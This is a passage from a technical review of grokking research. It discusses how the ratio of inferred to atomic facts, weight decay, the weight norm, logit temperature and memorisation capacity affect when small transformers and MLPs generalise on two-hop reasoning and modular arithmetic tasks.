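The main test used two-hop facts that follow from the 38,000 ordinary facts but were not in the training set. A harder test combined two isolated facts. The network was an eight-layer transformer trained with AdamW, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of λ = 0.1.

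### The effect of the ratio

The ratio φ is the number of inferred facts in the training set divided by the number of ordinary atomic facts, which is 38,000. At φ = 7.2, the network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, and until then its accuracy on the main test never rose above 9.2%. Test accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, which is a clear case of grokking.

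Higher ratios brought generalisation sooner. At φ = 18, test accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, so it did not grok.

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) found a weaker effect of the same kind. Their networks sorted three entities by a stored value, such as height, and wrote out the values before answering. In that task, the ratio φ mainly affected how quickly test accuracy rose. As φ increased from 3.6 to 12.6, the step at which accuracy reached half its final level fell from about 86,000 to 55,000, while the final level hardly changed, at 89% and 91%.

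Raising φ also makes the dataset larger. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues kept φ at 9 and changed the number of entities, so that atomic and inferred facts increased together. The gap between the training and test curves stayed roughly the same. Other ratios gave the same result, and the team concluded that the ratio matters, not the dataset's size.

However, they plotted these curves against epochs. With a fixed batch size, an epoch takes twice as many steps when the dataset is twice as large. The grokking delay therefore grew with the dataset when measured in steps, but stayed about the same relative to the time the network took to fit its training data.

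Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the idea of a critical dataset size, although they present it as a correction. In modular addition, extra equations increase only the storage needed to memorise. With factual data, extra entities also bring extra atomic facts, which a network has to store even if it knows the rule. The storage needed to memorise and the storage needed to use the rule then rise together unless φ rises too. If the set of atomic facts is fixed, a critical value of φ is equivalent to a critical dataset size.

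### New facts, not repeated ones

"Oversampling" is a loose name for this change, because raising φ adds more distinct inferred facts to the training set without repeating any of them more often.

With batches of 512 examples, each training fact comes up about 23 times in 14,000 steps at φ = 7.2, but only about 10 times at φ = 18. Inferred facts as a group, however, rise from 87% of the training examples to 94%. Repeating the same inferred facts could shift the mixture in a similar way, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

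The ratio φ also has a ceiling in this world, because each ordinary fact can combine with only about 19 others as its second hop. This gives about 722,000 possible two-hop facts. The training set contains 38% of them at φ = 7.2 and 95% at φ = 18. Raising φ therefore increases both the number of inferred facts per atomic fact and the share of all possible inferences that the network has seen.

### How the network combines two facts

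Wang and colleagues studied what the network does after grokking by translating its internal states into the symbols they most resembled, and by replacing individual states with ones from other questions to see whether the answer changed.

After grokking, the network looks up the two facts one after the other:

1. The lower layers, up to layer 5, find the first fact and hold the bridge entity, Michelle, at the position of the first relation.
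2. The upper layers combine Michelle with the second relation, "born in", and look up 1964.

When the network had only just fitted its training data, Michelle could already be read from the state at layer 5, but replacing that state had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew greatly during grokking. The researchers conclude that the network first links the whole question directly to its answer and later builds the second lookup.

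Being able to read the bridge entity isn't a good sign of reasoning, though. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, could read it in 92% of cases while their network was still memorising. As test accuracy rose, the network came to represent the same entity more consistently. At first, its internal state for Michelle depended heavily on which fact had led to her. Later, these states became much more alike, so the upper layers could treat them the same way.

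### Counting stored facts

The generalising circuit needs two copies of some facts because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot look up a fact that only the lower layers store. With A atomic facts, the circuit stores at most 2A facts. The lower layers store all A, and the upper layers store a second copy of those that appear as second hops.

A memorising network stores the A atomic facts and all φA inferred facts in its training set, or A(1 + φ) in total. Dividing one count by the other gives

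$$\frac{A(1+\phi)}{2A} = \frac{1+\phi}{2}$$

On this argument, the number of atomic facts doesn't affect which of the two solutions is more efficient, because adding entities at a fixed φ makes both larger in the same proportion.

| φ | Facts stored by memorising | Most facts stored by the two-hop circuit | Ratio of stored facts | Ratio of weight norms, if every fact adds equally to the squared norm |
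|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2A | 2A | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5A | 2A | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 7.2 | 8.2A | 2A | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 19A | 2A | 9.5 | 3.1 |

The last column depends on an assumption that Wang and colleagues don't test. They use the number of stored facts as a stand-in for a solution's complexity and don't measure the weight norm each solution needs. Memorised examples contribute equally to the norm in the linear model, but in a transformer many facts share the same weights, so the norm might grow more slowly than the count. The second copy of a fact might also add more or less to the norm than the first, and the count leaves out whatever weights the network needs to connect the two lookups.

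"Too expensive" means that memorising would require weights that are too large in magnitude, not that the network has too few of them. The eight-layer network has about 57 million weights, excluding its symbol tables. Even at φ = 18, that is nearly 80 weights per training fact, about as many as Power and colleagues' network had per equation.

Ye and colleagues found a result that fits the count better than it fits the ratio. When they left the atomic facts out of training, their network still learned to answer new two-hop questions. It learned much sooner when they put the ordinary atomic facts back, although this lowers the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. The atomic facts add A items to what a memorising network must store, but add nothing for a network with the two-hop circuit, which needs those facts anyway.

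Ye and colleagues explain the speed-up differently. The atomic question "Barack, wife" and the two-hop question "Barack, wife, born in" produce the same internal state at "wife", because the network reads from left to right. Training on the atomic fact therefore helps shape the state that the second lookup uses.

### What weight decay adds

If storing more facts requires larger weights, a higher φ makes the rule more efficient relative to memorising, and weight decay should favour the rule more strongly.

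Wang and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay with 2,000 entities and φ = 9. As they expected, the model generalised earlier when decay was stronger. This is evidence that weight decay shortens the delay before generalisation, but not that it makes eventual generalisation more likely. The storage argument also suggests that weight decay is more effective when φ is high, but their results don't show whether this is true because they varied φ and weight decay in separate experiments.

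The timing raises a problem at high ratios. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would take about 69,000 steps to halve a weight. At φ = 7.2, generalisation took roughly 700,000 steps, leaving plenty of time for weight decay to remove memorised answers.

At φ = 18, the network generalised before it had finished fitting its training data, which took no more than 25,000 steps. Weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight by at most 22% in that time, so it probably had little to do with this result. A network that sees almost every combination, each only a few times, may lower its loss faster by learning the rule than by storing hundreds of thousands of answers. This explanation doesn't require the rule to have smaller weights than the stored answers.

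### Facts the circuit cannot reach

Wang and colleagues' network failed the harder test completely. Even after 2 million steps, it could not combine two isolated facts, although it had learned both. Wang and colleagues explain this by where the two-hop circuit looks up each fact. Training on an isolated fact stores it in the lower layers, but the second lookup takes place in the upper layers, and no training example requires a copy there.

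If that is right, isolated facts should work as first hops but not as second hops. Ye and colleagues tested each position separately and found this pattern. Their network first memorised, then learned to combine ordinary facts, and much later learned to use an isolated fact as a first hop. It never learned to use one as a second hop. The late success with first hops occurred when 80% of the atomic facts were ordinary, but not when 50% or 30% were.

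In another experiment, they removed certain ordinary facts from the second position in every two-hop training example. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in that position, but its other answers were unaffected. It learned to use the remaining facts in the second position sooner if they appeared there more often in training.

The ratio φ is the average number of two-hop training examples in which an ordinary fact is the second hop. Because φ is an average, two datasets with the same φ can give very different results for a particular fact. An isolated fact is never the second hop in a two-hop training example, however high φ is.

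Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026) repeated the experiment at φ = 7.2 and examined what the upper layers do with a single fact. The lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers only need to pass it to the output. A linear formula predicted the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. When they trained the upper layers to look up isolated facts from internal states instead of symbols, accuracy on isolated second hops improved substantially.

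A comparison task shows that not every kind of inference has this problem. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, such as age, and trained a network to say which of two entities had the higher value. The network looked up both values in parallel in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. After a long delay, it could also compare entities whose facts had never appeared in a training comparison. The rule requires storing A facts, while memorising requires A(1 + φ), so the rule has a larger advantage here than in the two-hop task.

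For two-hop questions, using the same layers twice has a similar effect, because both lookups can then use the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, and the network eventually learned to combine isolated facts. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, got the same result by running a four-layer network several times on each question. The network needed about 7,000 epochs with two passes and 2,000 with four, while an ordinary eight-layer network never learned to combine the facts.

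Another solution is to keep the architecture and change how the atomic facts are presented. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used an ordinary eight-layer transformer and a smaller world of 200 entities with φ = 12.6. They added a second version of each atomic fact with a meaningless placeholder symbol, which moved the relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question.

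After a delay, the network then learned to combine isolated facts. It failed to learn this when only the isolated facts had the extra version, and learned it only partly when some isolated facts lacked it. Without two-hop training examples, it could not answer any two-hop questions. The successful change added no inferred facts, so φ stayed the same while accuracy on isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect.

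Weight decay may also help here. The *identity bridge* method trains a network to map each bridge entity to itself. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that this method stops being enough as the dataset becomes more complex, but that either weight decay or smaller starting weights restores much of the accuracy on isolated facts. The method did not work when Venuto and Venuto tried it without two-hop examples in their harder setting.

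### Reaching the same circuit sooner

The most direct way to deal with isolated facts is to connect them to other facts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using a network whose layers share weights. When left to grok, the network fitted its training data in about 100,000 steps but took about a million to reliably answer questions that combined two isolated facts.

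The researchers then added training examples that paired each isolated fact with ordinary facts, in both positions. They kept questions that combined two isolated facts out of the training set. The network now answered these questions correctly within 300,000 steps, finding the bridge entity as an intermediate step, as the grokked network did. He and colleagues conclude that the long delay gives the network time to connect facts with few examples to a circuit it already uses for the others, rather than producing a better way of reasoning.

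When He and colleagues added examples only for the second position, test accuracy still rose late, but the bridge entity no longer appeared in the middle layers. They call this fake grokking. The label depends partly on reading the network's internal states, which Ye and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how it reasons. But He and colleagues also trained these networks on 2,000 new facts, and those that showed fake grokking did not learn to combine new facts with old ones.

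Even the networks with the proper circuit could immediately use a new fact only as a first hop, not as a second hop. A late jump in test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned a rule it can apply to any fact it stores.

### Ratio or coverage

φ may also matter for reasons other than storage. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how much evidence the data give that two parts of a question are interchangeable. For example, "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both refer to Michelle. A network can learn this from training questions that continue both phrases in the same way, such as questions about where the person was born. The more continuations the two phrases share in training, the stronger the evidence.

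Chang and colleagues trained transformers on random two-step tasks with 50 symbols and 10,000 examples. The transformers learned to answer new questions that had many shared continuations much sooner than questions that had few. On questions with none, accuracy stayed at chance however long training lasted.

This idea also explains Wang and colleagues' main results. In their world, each bridge entity has about 19 possible continuations, and a given phrase appears with any one of them in training with probability φ/19. Two phrases that lead to the same entity therefore share, on average,

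$$19\left(\frac{\phi}{19}\right)^2 = \frac{\phi^2}{19}$$

continuations. That is 1.5 at φ = 5.4, 2.7 at φ = 7.2 and 17 at φ = 18. The number of entities doesn't appear in the formula, so coverage also predicts that adding entities at a fixed φ makes little difference. The experiment that separated ratio from size can't tell coverage from storage.

Giving each entity more relations would help distinguish the storage explanation from the coverage explanation. With 40 relations instead of 20, the storage count at a given φ would be the same, but two phrases would share only half as many continuations. The network should generalise about as quickly as before if storage matters, but should need a higher φ if coverage does.

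Chang and colleagues have evidence close to this test, because the number of continuations in their tasks grows with the number of symbols, n. They proved that a learner that relies on shared continuations, and needs at least k of them as evidence, requires a number of training examples that grows roughly as

$$N \propto n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the value of 2.25 for k = 2. The number of atomic facts behind the task grows only as n², so the number of examples needed per atomic fact rises by about 20% each time n doubles. Under a storage argument with a fixed break-even ratio, it would not rise.

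The exponent was also the same for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, and it was robust to changes in weight decay. Both results support the coverage explanation over the storage one. However, Chang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it generalised within 100 epochs of fitting its training data. Their law therefore describes how much data a network needs to generalise fairly soon after fitting that data, and a network with less data might still grok later.

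### Longer chains of facts

Results on questions with more hops are also hard to explain by counting stored facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In their larger dataset, each person had 20 relations. They started with 20,000 two-hop questions and, for longer chains, increased the number of questions until test accuracy passed 80%.

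| Hops | Atomic facts behind the questions | Training questions needed | Questions per atomic fact | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 50% or less |
| 3 | 6,000 | 200,000 | 33 | 25% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 2,000,000 | 250 | 12.5% |

With three hops, a generalising circuit might need three copies of the atomic facts, or 3A. A network that memorises 100,000 training questions has to store almost 18A, yet test accuracy with that many questions was only 4.9%, compared with 94.6% with 200,000. The researchers trained these networks for only 20,000 steps, so the network with the smaller dataset may have grokked with longer training. Counting stored facts may correctly identify the more efficient solution, but it doesn't predict how much data a network needs to find that solution in a given time.

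Yao and colleagues traced the growing need for data to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they greatly reduced that number by allowing only one relation in each of the first two positions, networks learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

A single threshold for φ is therefore unlikely to apply to every dataset. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the idea to real text. It defines the ratio separately for each relation and describes the thresholds as approximate and dependent on the architecture.

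## Does weight size carry the effect of weight decay?

The storage argument and the efficiency and drift accounts all assume that weight decay favours the rule by keeping a network's weights small. If so, setting the weight norm directly should have the same effect. On the rival accounts, weight size matters only when it changes something else, such as how quickly useful features develop or how large the logits become.

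AdamW's weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it shrinks the weight vector without changing its direction. Only the updates from the loss turn the weights towards the rule. Weight decay under AdamW can therefore affect grokking only by making the weights smaller, but it is still unclear which consequence of smaller weights matters.

### Loss at a fixed weight size

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) ran the first test in *Omnigrok*. They trained each network at a fixed weight norm, rescaling all the weights after each step, and recorded the final training and test loss at each norm. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high when the weights were too small to fit the data and close to zero at every larger norm. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with a minimum at an intermediate norm. Above that norm, a network could fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new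 examples.

In this picture, a network groks when its initial weights are too large. As in the drift account, weight decay then slowly reduces the weight norm, in this case to a level where the test loss is low. A network that starts with small weights should generalise immediately.

This happened when small networks were trained to imitate another network from 100 examples. Networks whose starting weights were half the usual size generalised quickly at every decay strength, including zero. Networks whose starting weights were twice the usual size never generalised without weight decay, grokked with a little of it, and generalised sooner with more.

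Liu and colleagues then produced grokking on ordinary data by using small training sets and enlarging the starting weights:

- **Images.** With 1,000 of the usual 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a network fitted its training data quickly and improved on new images much later.
- **Text.** A network that classified film reviews, with six times the usual starting weights, fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000. The rise was gradual.
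- **Molecules.** A network that predicted a property of molecules started with three times the usual weights, and its test loss fell sharply at around 10,000 steps. With the usual starting weights there was no such delay.

Transformers can grok modular addition even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues found that a transformer's weight norm rose while the model memorised the equations, then fell below its starting value as the model generalised. When they held the norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together, so the model generalised without grokking.

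The molecule runs fit this explanation less well because they used no weight decay. Something else must have improved the solution, and the researchers suggest an unidentified form of implicit regularisation. They also describe the U-shaped curve as common in practice, not as a general law.

### What else large starting weights change

Larger starting weights also make the network's outputs larger, which delays the development of useful features. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is why a larger starting norm delays grokking. They compared larger starting weights, a multiplier on the output, and smaller target values. All three had equivalent effects on grokking, although the last two don't change the starting weights. The shared effect therefore can't come from the starting norm, but it could come from slow feature learning.

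Experiments that change only the starting weights can't settle the matter. It is more informative to control the norm throughout training.

### Holding the norm throughout training

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first let networks train freely on addition modulo 59. The norm rose during memorisation and then fell under weight decay. At λ = 1, test accuracy reached 90% when the norm was about 55. This critical norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the addition table used for training rose from 30% to 65%. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the critical norm stayed at about 49.

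The critical norm changed with weight decay, from about 49 at λ = 3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3. Because networks with weak decay grokked at 63, the stable value of 55 is not a threshold that every network has to reach to learn the rule. The critical norm also grew with task size, from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97.

The researchers then held the norm at chosen multiples of the critical value, again by rescaling the weights after every step. The rescaling cancels AdamW's weight decay almost exactly, because both multiply all the weights by a common factor. In effect, these networks trained at a fixed size with no weight decay. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy:

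| Held norm, relative to the critical norm | Two-layer MLP | One-layer attention model without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so none of these values is a threshold, but the norm had a large effect on timing. In the MLP, raising the norm by a tenth of its critical value roughly doubled the time to grok, and the effect was about the same for four moduli from 41 to 71. In the attention model, the same increase multiplied the time by almost five.

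A larger norm also makes each training step smaller relative to the weights, which could slow learning by itself, but this effect is too weak to explain these results. From the lowest to the highest norm in the MLP, the relative step size fell by about a third, while the time to grok grew 19-fold. Even an eightfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

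When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the norm drifted back, and the time to grok stayed within about 15% of normal. Small starting weights made no lasting difference either. In this setup, the norm matters far more during the long stretch between fitting the training data and generalising than it does at the start.

Below the critical norm, the held networks had the same relation between norm and grokking time as freely trained networks with stronger weight decay. This is the most direct evidence that weight decay speeds up grokking by shrinking the weights.

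The paper also argues that no decay strength can reproduce the slow runs above the critical norm. This is doubtful, because the comparison covered only strengths from 1 to 8, and the paper's own runs at λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the clamp at 1.15.

A smaller weight norm does not always help networks generalise. For addition modulo 31, networks held at 0.85 times the critical norm memorised the data but did not generalise in the time allowed.

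The effect of weight size also depends on the architecture. Many transformers contain LayerNorm, which rescales the values passed between layers, so the size of most weights no longer affects the output. In an attention model with LayerNorm, the total weight norm at grokking varied widely. Holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value changed the time to grokking by at most a factor of two.

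### Weight size or logit size

Holding the norm high also makes the logits larger. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, separates logit size from the norm by dividing the network's logits by a constant, called the temperature, before computing the loss. This changes the logits that enter the loss without changing the norm, because the temperature isn't a weight.

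| Held norm, relative to the critical norm | Temperature | Size of the logits, modulo 59 | Steps to grok, modulo 59 | Steps to grok, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 | 1,775 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 | 6,050 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 | 3,050 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 | 2,188 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 | 1,762 |

Raising the weight norm by 15% more than tripled the time to grok. At the same higher norm, a temperature of 1.7 brought the time back to slightly below its original value. The temperature that restored the original logit size removed 83% of the added delay for modulo 59 and 89% for modulo 97. The time to fit the training data hardly changed, so the temperature wasn't simply speeding up all learning.

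The loss formula suggests that this happens because smaller logits leave the network more training error to learn from. In the earlier example with 97 possible answers, dividing the logits by 1.7 reduces a gap of 10 to 5.9 and raises the loss from 0.004 to 0.24, more than a fiftyfold increase. Weight decay has a similar effect when it shrinks the weights and, with them, the logits.

Truong also checked whether the constant rescaling was distorting training. After 800 steps on addition modulo 59, identical copies of a network continued training at different fixed weight norms. Copies held at their current norm took another 7,200 steps to grok, while copies held 15% higher took 24,162. Both groups underwent the same kind of rescaling, so the difference came from the norm itself.

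Rounding errors complicate the results at the highest norms. At 1.25 times the critical norm, networks in single precision grokked after about 25,000 steps, while those in double precision had not grokked after 60,000. As with slingshots, the errors seem to have pushed the networks out of their memorising solutions. The networks that grokked at 1.30 times the critical norm in the earlier study may also have done so only because of rounding errors. The finding that a high norm only delays grokking is therefore well supported up to about 15% above the critical norm, but not much beyond it.

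Faster feature learning could also explain the temperature result. Dividing the logits by 1.7 is the same as multiplying the output by 0.59, and Kumar and colleagues use this kind of change to make features develop sooner. The shorter delay could come from the larger training signal, from faster feature learning, or from both.

Logit size also fails to explain two of Truong's own results. In a transformer without LayerNorm, raising the norm by 15% increased the time to grok from 1,238 steps to 16,112, but the logits at that point fell from 208 to 165. Truong considers the transformer's logits too erratic for a precise estimate. Under squared error, the targets fix the size of the outputs, yet the higher norm still made grokking take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long.

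### Grokking while the L2 norm rises

If grokking required a small L2 norm, networks should not grok while that norm is growing. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced the L2 penalty with two others. An L1 penalty favours solutions with few non-zero weights, and a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, favours low-rank matrices.

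Both produced grokking in an MLP learning addition modulo 97, and weaker penalties led to longer delays. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose while the network generalised. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with an L1 penalty, but they used a transformer and tried only three penalty strengths.

A model with two coefficients shows how the two norms can move in opposite directions. Its output is $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$, and the true rule is $a_1 = 0$, $a_2 = 1$. The only training example has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ and a target of 2, so any coefficients with $a_1 + 2a_2 = 2$ fit it exactly.

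| Solution | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the smallest L2 norm | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| True rule | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A weak L1 penalty moves the model from the first solution to the second. As it moves, its L1 norm falls, its L2 norm rises, and it learns the rule. An L2 penalty would keep it at the first solution indefinitely.

Notsawo and colleagues found the same in a model with 100 coefficients, trained on 30 examples of a rule in which only five coefficients are non-zero. With a weak L1 penalty, the model fitted the training data first and recovered the rule much later. With large starting weights and only an L2 penalty, the test error still dropped abruptly late in training, but the model never found the rule. The error dropped because the random starting weights shrank, as in Xu and colleagues' ridge regression experiment. With an L2 penalty,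 deeper versions of the model, where each coefficient is a product of several weights, did find the rule.

They also proved that, for a broad class of penalties, the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the penalty's strength and the learning rate. The penalty has to favour the rule, but it doesn't have to be L2. A delay proportional to 1/λ is therefore evidence of a slow pull from some penalty, but is little help in deciding whether the L2 norm is the quantity that matters.

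There is a theoretical reason to expect small weights and simple rules to go together. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision δ. For a function f whose shortest program is K bits long, Musat proved that as K grows,

$$\min \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

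where the minimum is over all such networks that compute f, and p = 1 or 2 gives the L1 or squared L2 norm. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need a value of roughly 50,000.

The result holds for both norms because every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so the network with the smallest norm has few non-zero weights, each as small as possible. In the two-coefficient model, where weights can take any value, minimising one norm gives a different solution from minimising the other. The theorem also concerns the best possible network, which training may not find.

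### Giving the network part of the solution

Other experiments test whether weight size still explains the delay when the network is helped towards the rule. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained an MLP on addition modulo 67 until it generalised. They then deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. The pruned network, which they call a grokked ticket, generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data.

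Deleting weights lowers the norm, so Minegishi and colleagues also trained full networks with starting weights scaled down to match the ticket's L1 or L2 norm. These took much longer to generalise than the ticket. Networks pruned to the same extent by other methods did no better than the original network. The researchers conclude that the ticket helps because of which connections it keeps.

This control is limited because it matches only the starting norm, and Truong and colleagues found that a change in the starting norm soon disappears. The ticket was also selected from a network that had already learned the rule, so it gave the new network a head start on the solution.

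In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had memorised its data and let an algorithm choose which weights to delete, without changing the others. Test accuracy reached 92%. So weight decay isn't the only way to turn a memorising network into one that generalises. But deleting weights also lowers the norm, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the network's new structure or its smaller norm raised the accuracy.

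In *When Data Falls Short*, transformers learned addition modulo 107 partly by copying the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. With only 20% of the addition table and no weight decay, they generalised while their weight norm rose. Without those probabilities, they did not generalise within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. A falling norm is therefore unnecessary when training supplies this much information about the rule.

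The most careful test of structure against size is by Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*. It used a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm on addition modulo 97, with a second loss added to the usual one. This second loss pulled together the network's internal representations of equations in the same group and pushed apart the rest. Howe varied only how the equations were grouped:

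| Extra loss | Runs that generalised within 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same a + b (right structure) | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same a − b (wrong, but related) | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups of the same sizes | 0 of 20 |
| None, but with the norm forced to follow the a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but a network can represent it with the same sines and cosines it uses for addition. Random groups have no pattern, so the network can only memorise them. Howe reports a companion experiment with groups based on bands of magnitude, which have a pattern but are not well suited to sines and cosines. Only one of 15 runs generalised. Whether the network learned addition seems to depend on whether the features needed to represent the groups are also useful for addition.

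The last row of the table shows the test of weight size, in which an extra loss raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. At those norms, networks trained the ordinary way never generalised but most networks with the right groups did, so norm alone doesn't determine whether a network generalises.

Keeping the logits moderate wasn't enough for generalisation either. The extra loss stopped the network becoming overconfident with both the right and the random groups, but it still failed to generalise with the random ones.

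The right groups didn't reliably speed up grokking. With the extra loss at its highest strength, the fastest run generalised in 2,000 steps, compared with 5,500 from the same starting weights without it. Other runs stalled, and the overall success rate was lower than with ordinary training.

Howe suspected that the inflated norm caused the stalls and held it at 45. All ten runs then generalised, typically 8.6 times as fast as ordinary training. The comparison does not include a run with the norm held at 45 but without the extra loss. In the similar attention model of Truong and colleagues, lowering the held norm by 15% made grokking about nine times as fast without any information about the task. Most of Howe's speed-up could therefore come from the smaller weights.

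### A cause, a clock or a by-product

In networks without LayerNorm trained with cross-entropy, weight size affects when grokking happens. The experiment with identical copies is hard to explain otherwise. The weight norm strongly affects how long the network takes to learn the rule, but the network can learn it at many different norms. Whether it learns the rule at all also depends on the data and on the features that training encourages.

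The total L2 norm is closer to a by-product than a cause in networks with LayerNorm, or when another penalty pushes the network towards the rule. This fits the efficiency account better than a literal version of the drift account, because a network held at a fixed norm cannot drift towards smaller weights but can still lower its loss by moving to a circuit that produces larger logits for that norm.

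The main uncertainty is whether large weights delay grokking because they leave too little training error or because they slow the development of features. Repeating the fixed-norm experiments with StableMax, which keeps a useful training signal when the logits are large, would help distinguish these explanations. If a 15% higher norm no longer tripled the delay, the cause would be the weak training signal from the ordinary softmax. If the delay still tripled, large weights would have to be slowing feature development or delaying grokking in some other way, which would also help explain why weight size matters under squared error.

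## Does hard-to-memorise data cause grokking or remove the delay?

A network can grok, in the strict sense, only if it memorises its training data first. Data that are hard to memorise should therefore have two opposing effects. They make the rule more efficient relative to memorising, which favours generalising in the end. They also slow down memorising, and a network that finds the rule before it has finished memorising has no grokking delay. Wang and colleagues saw both effects as they raised the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. Their network grokked at a ratio of 7.2 and generalised without a delay at 18.

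### Measuring difficulty in bits

A random answer with V equally likely values takes log₂ V bits to store, because no rule can predict it. Storing n such answers takes n log₂ V bits.

Division modulo 113, for example, has 113 × 112 = 12,656 equations, since nothing can be divided by 0. Half of them make a training set of 6,328. If a network chooses each answer from 115 symbols (the 113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), storing one answer takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, so storing all the training answers one by one takes about 43,300 bits.

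The probabilities a network gives to the right answers show how many bits it has stored:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log_2 V + \log_2 p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer on example i. A network that gives all 115 symbols equal probability scores zero. An example adds 5.85 bits if the right answer gets a probability of one half, and the maximum of 6.85 bits if it gets a probability of 1.

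To find a network's memorisation capacity, researchers train it on increasingly large sets of random data until M, the amount it memorises, stops growing. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-type transformers that had from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights). Each training example was a string of 64 random symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, which holds 704 bits. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, so one with a million parameters could hold roughly 5,100 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

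Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same method on small two-layer transformers and got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which probably explains part of the difference, since capacity in this sense depends on the training method as well as the network. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the 43,300 bits of the division example would fill about 55,000 parameters.

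### What happens when the data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained on real text from the web, which a network can partly predict from general patterns. To separate memorising from generalising, they counted as memorised only the information about a training text that a much better-trained reference model lacked. They found that on small datasets the networks memorised what they could. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity, and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a network with no room left to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads it to general patterns.

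They write in their abstract that "grokking" (their quotation marks) begins at this point, but they compare networks trained on datasets of different sizes, not early and late stages of one training run. In the body of the paper, they call the effect double descent, the usual name for test error that falls, rises and falls again as the model or the dataset grows. A network whose data exceed its capacity can't reach 100% training accuracy by memorising, so it can't grok in the strict sense.

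Huang and colleagues looked at the same situation within single runs. They varied the width of one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113, and measured capacity by giving every equation in the table a random answer. Their map of outcomes compares the size of the training set with this capacity and with the critical dataset size, above which the rule is the more efficient solution:

| Training set | Name in the paper | What happens |
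|---|---|---|
| Larger than capacity | Progression | The network memorises part of the data, then training and test accuracy rise together |
| Within capacity, above the critical size | Grokking | The network memorises everything and generalises much later |
| Within capacity, near the critical size | Semi-grokking | Test accuracy rises late but only part of the way |
| Within capacity, below the critical size | Ungrokking | The network only memorises |

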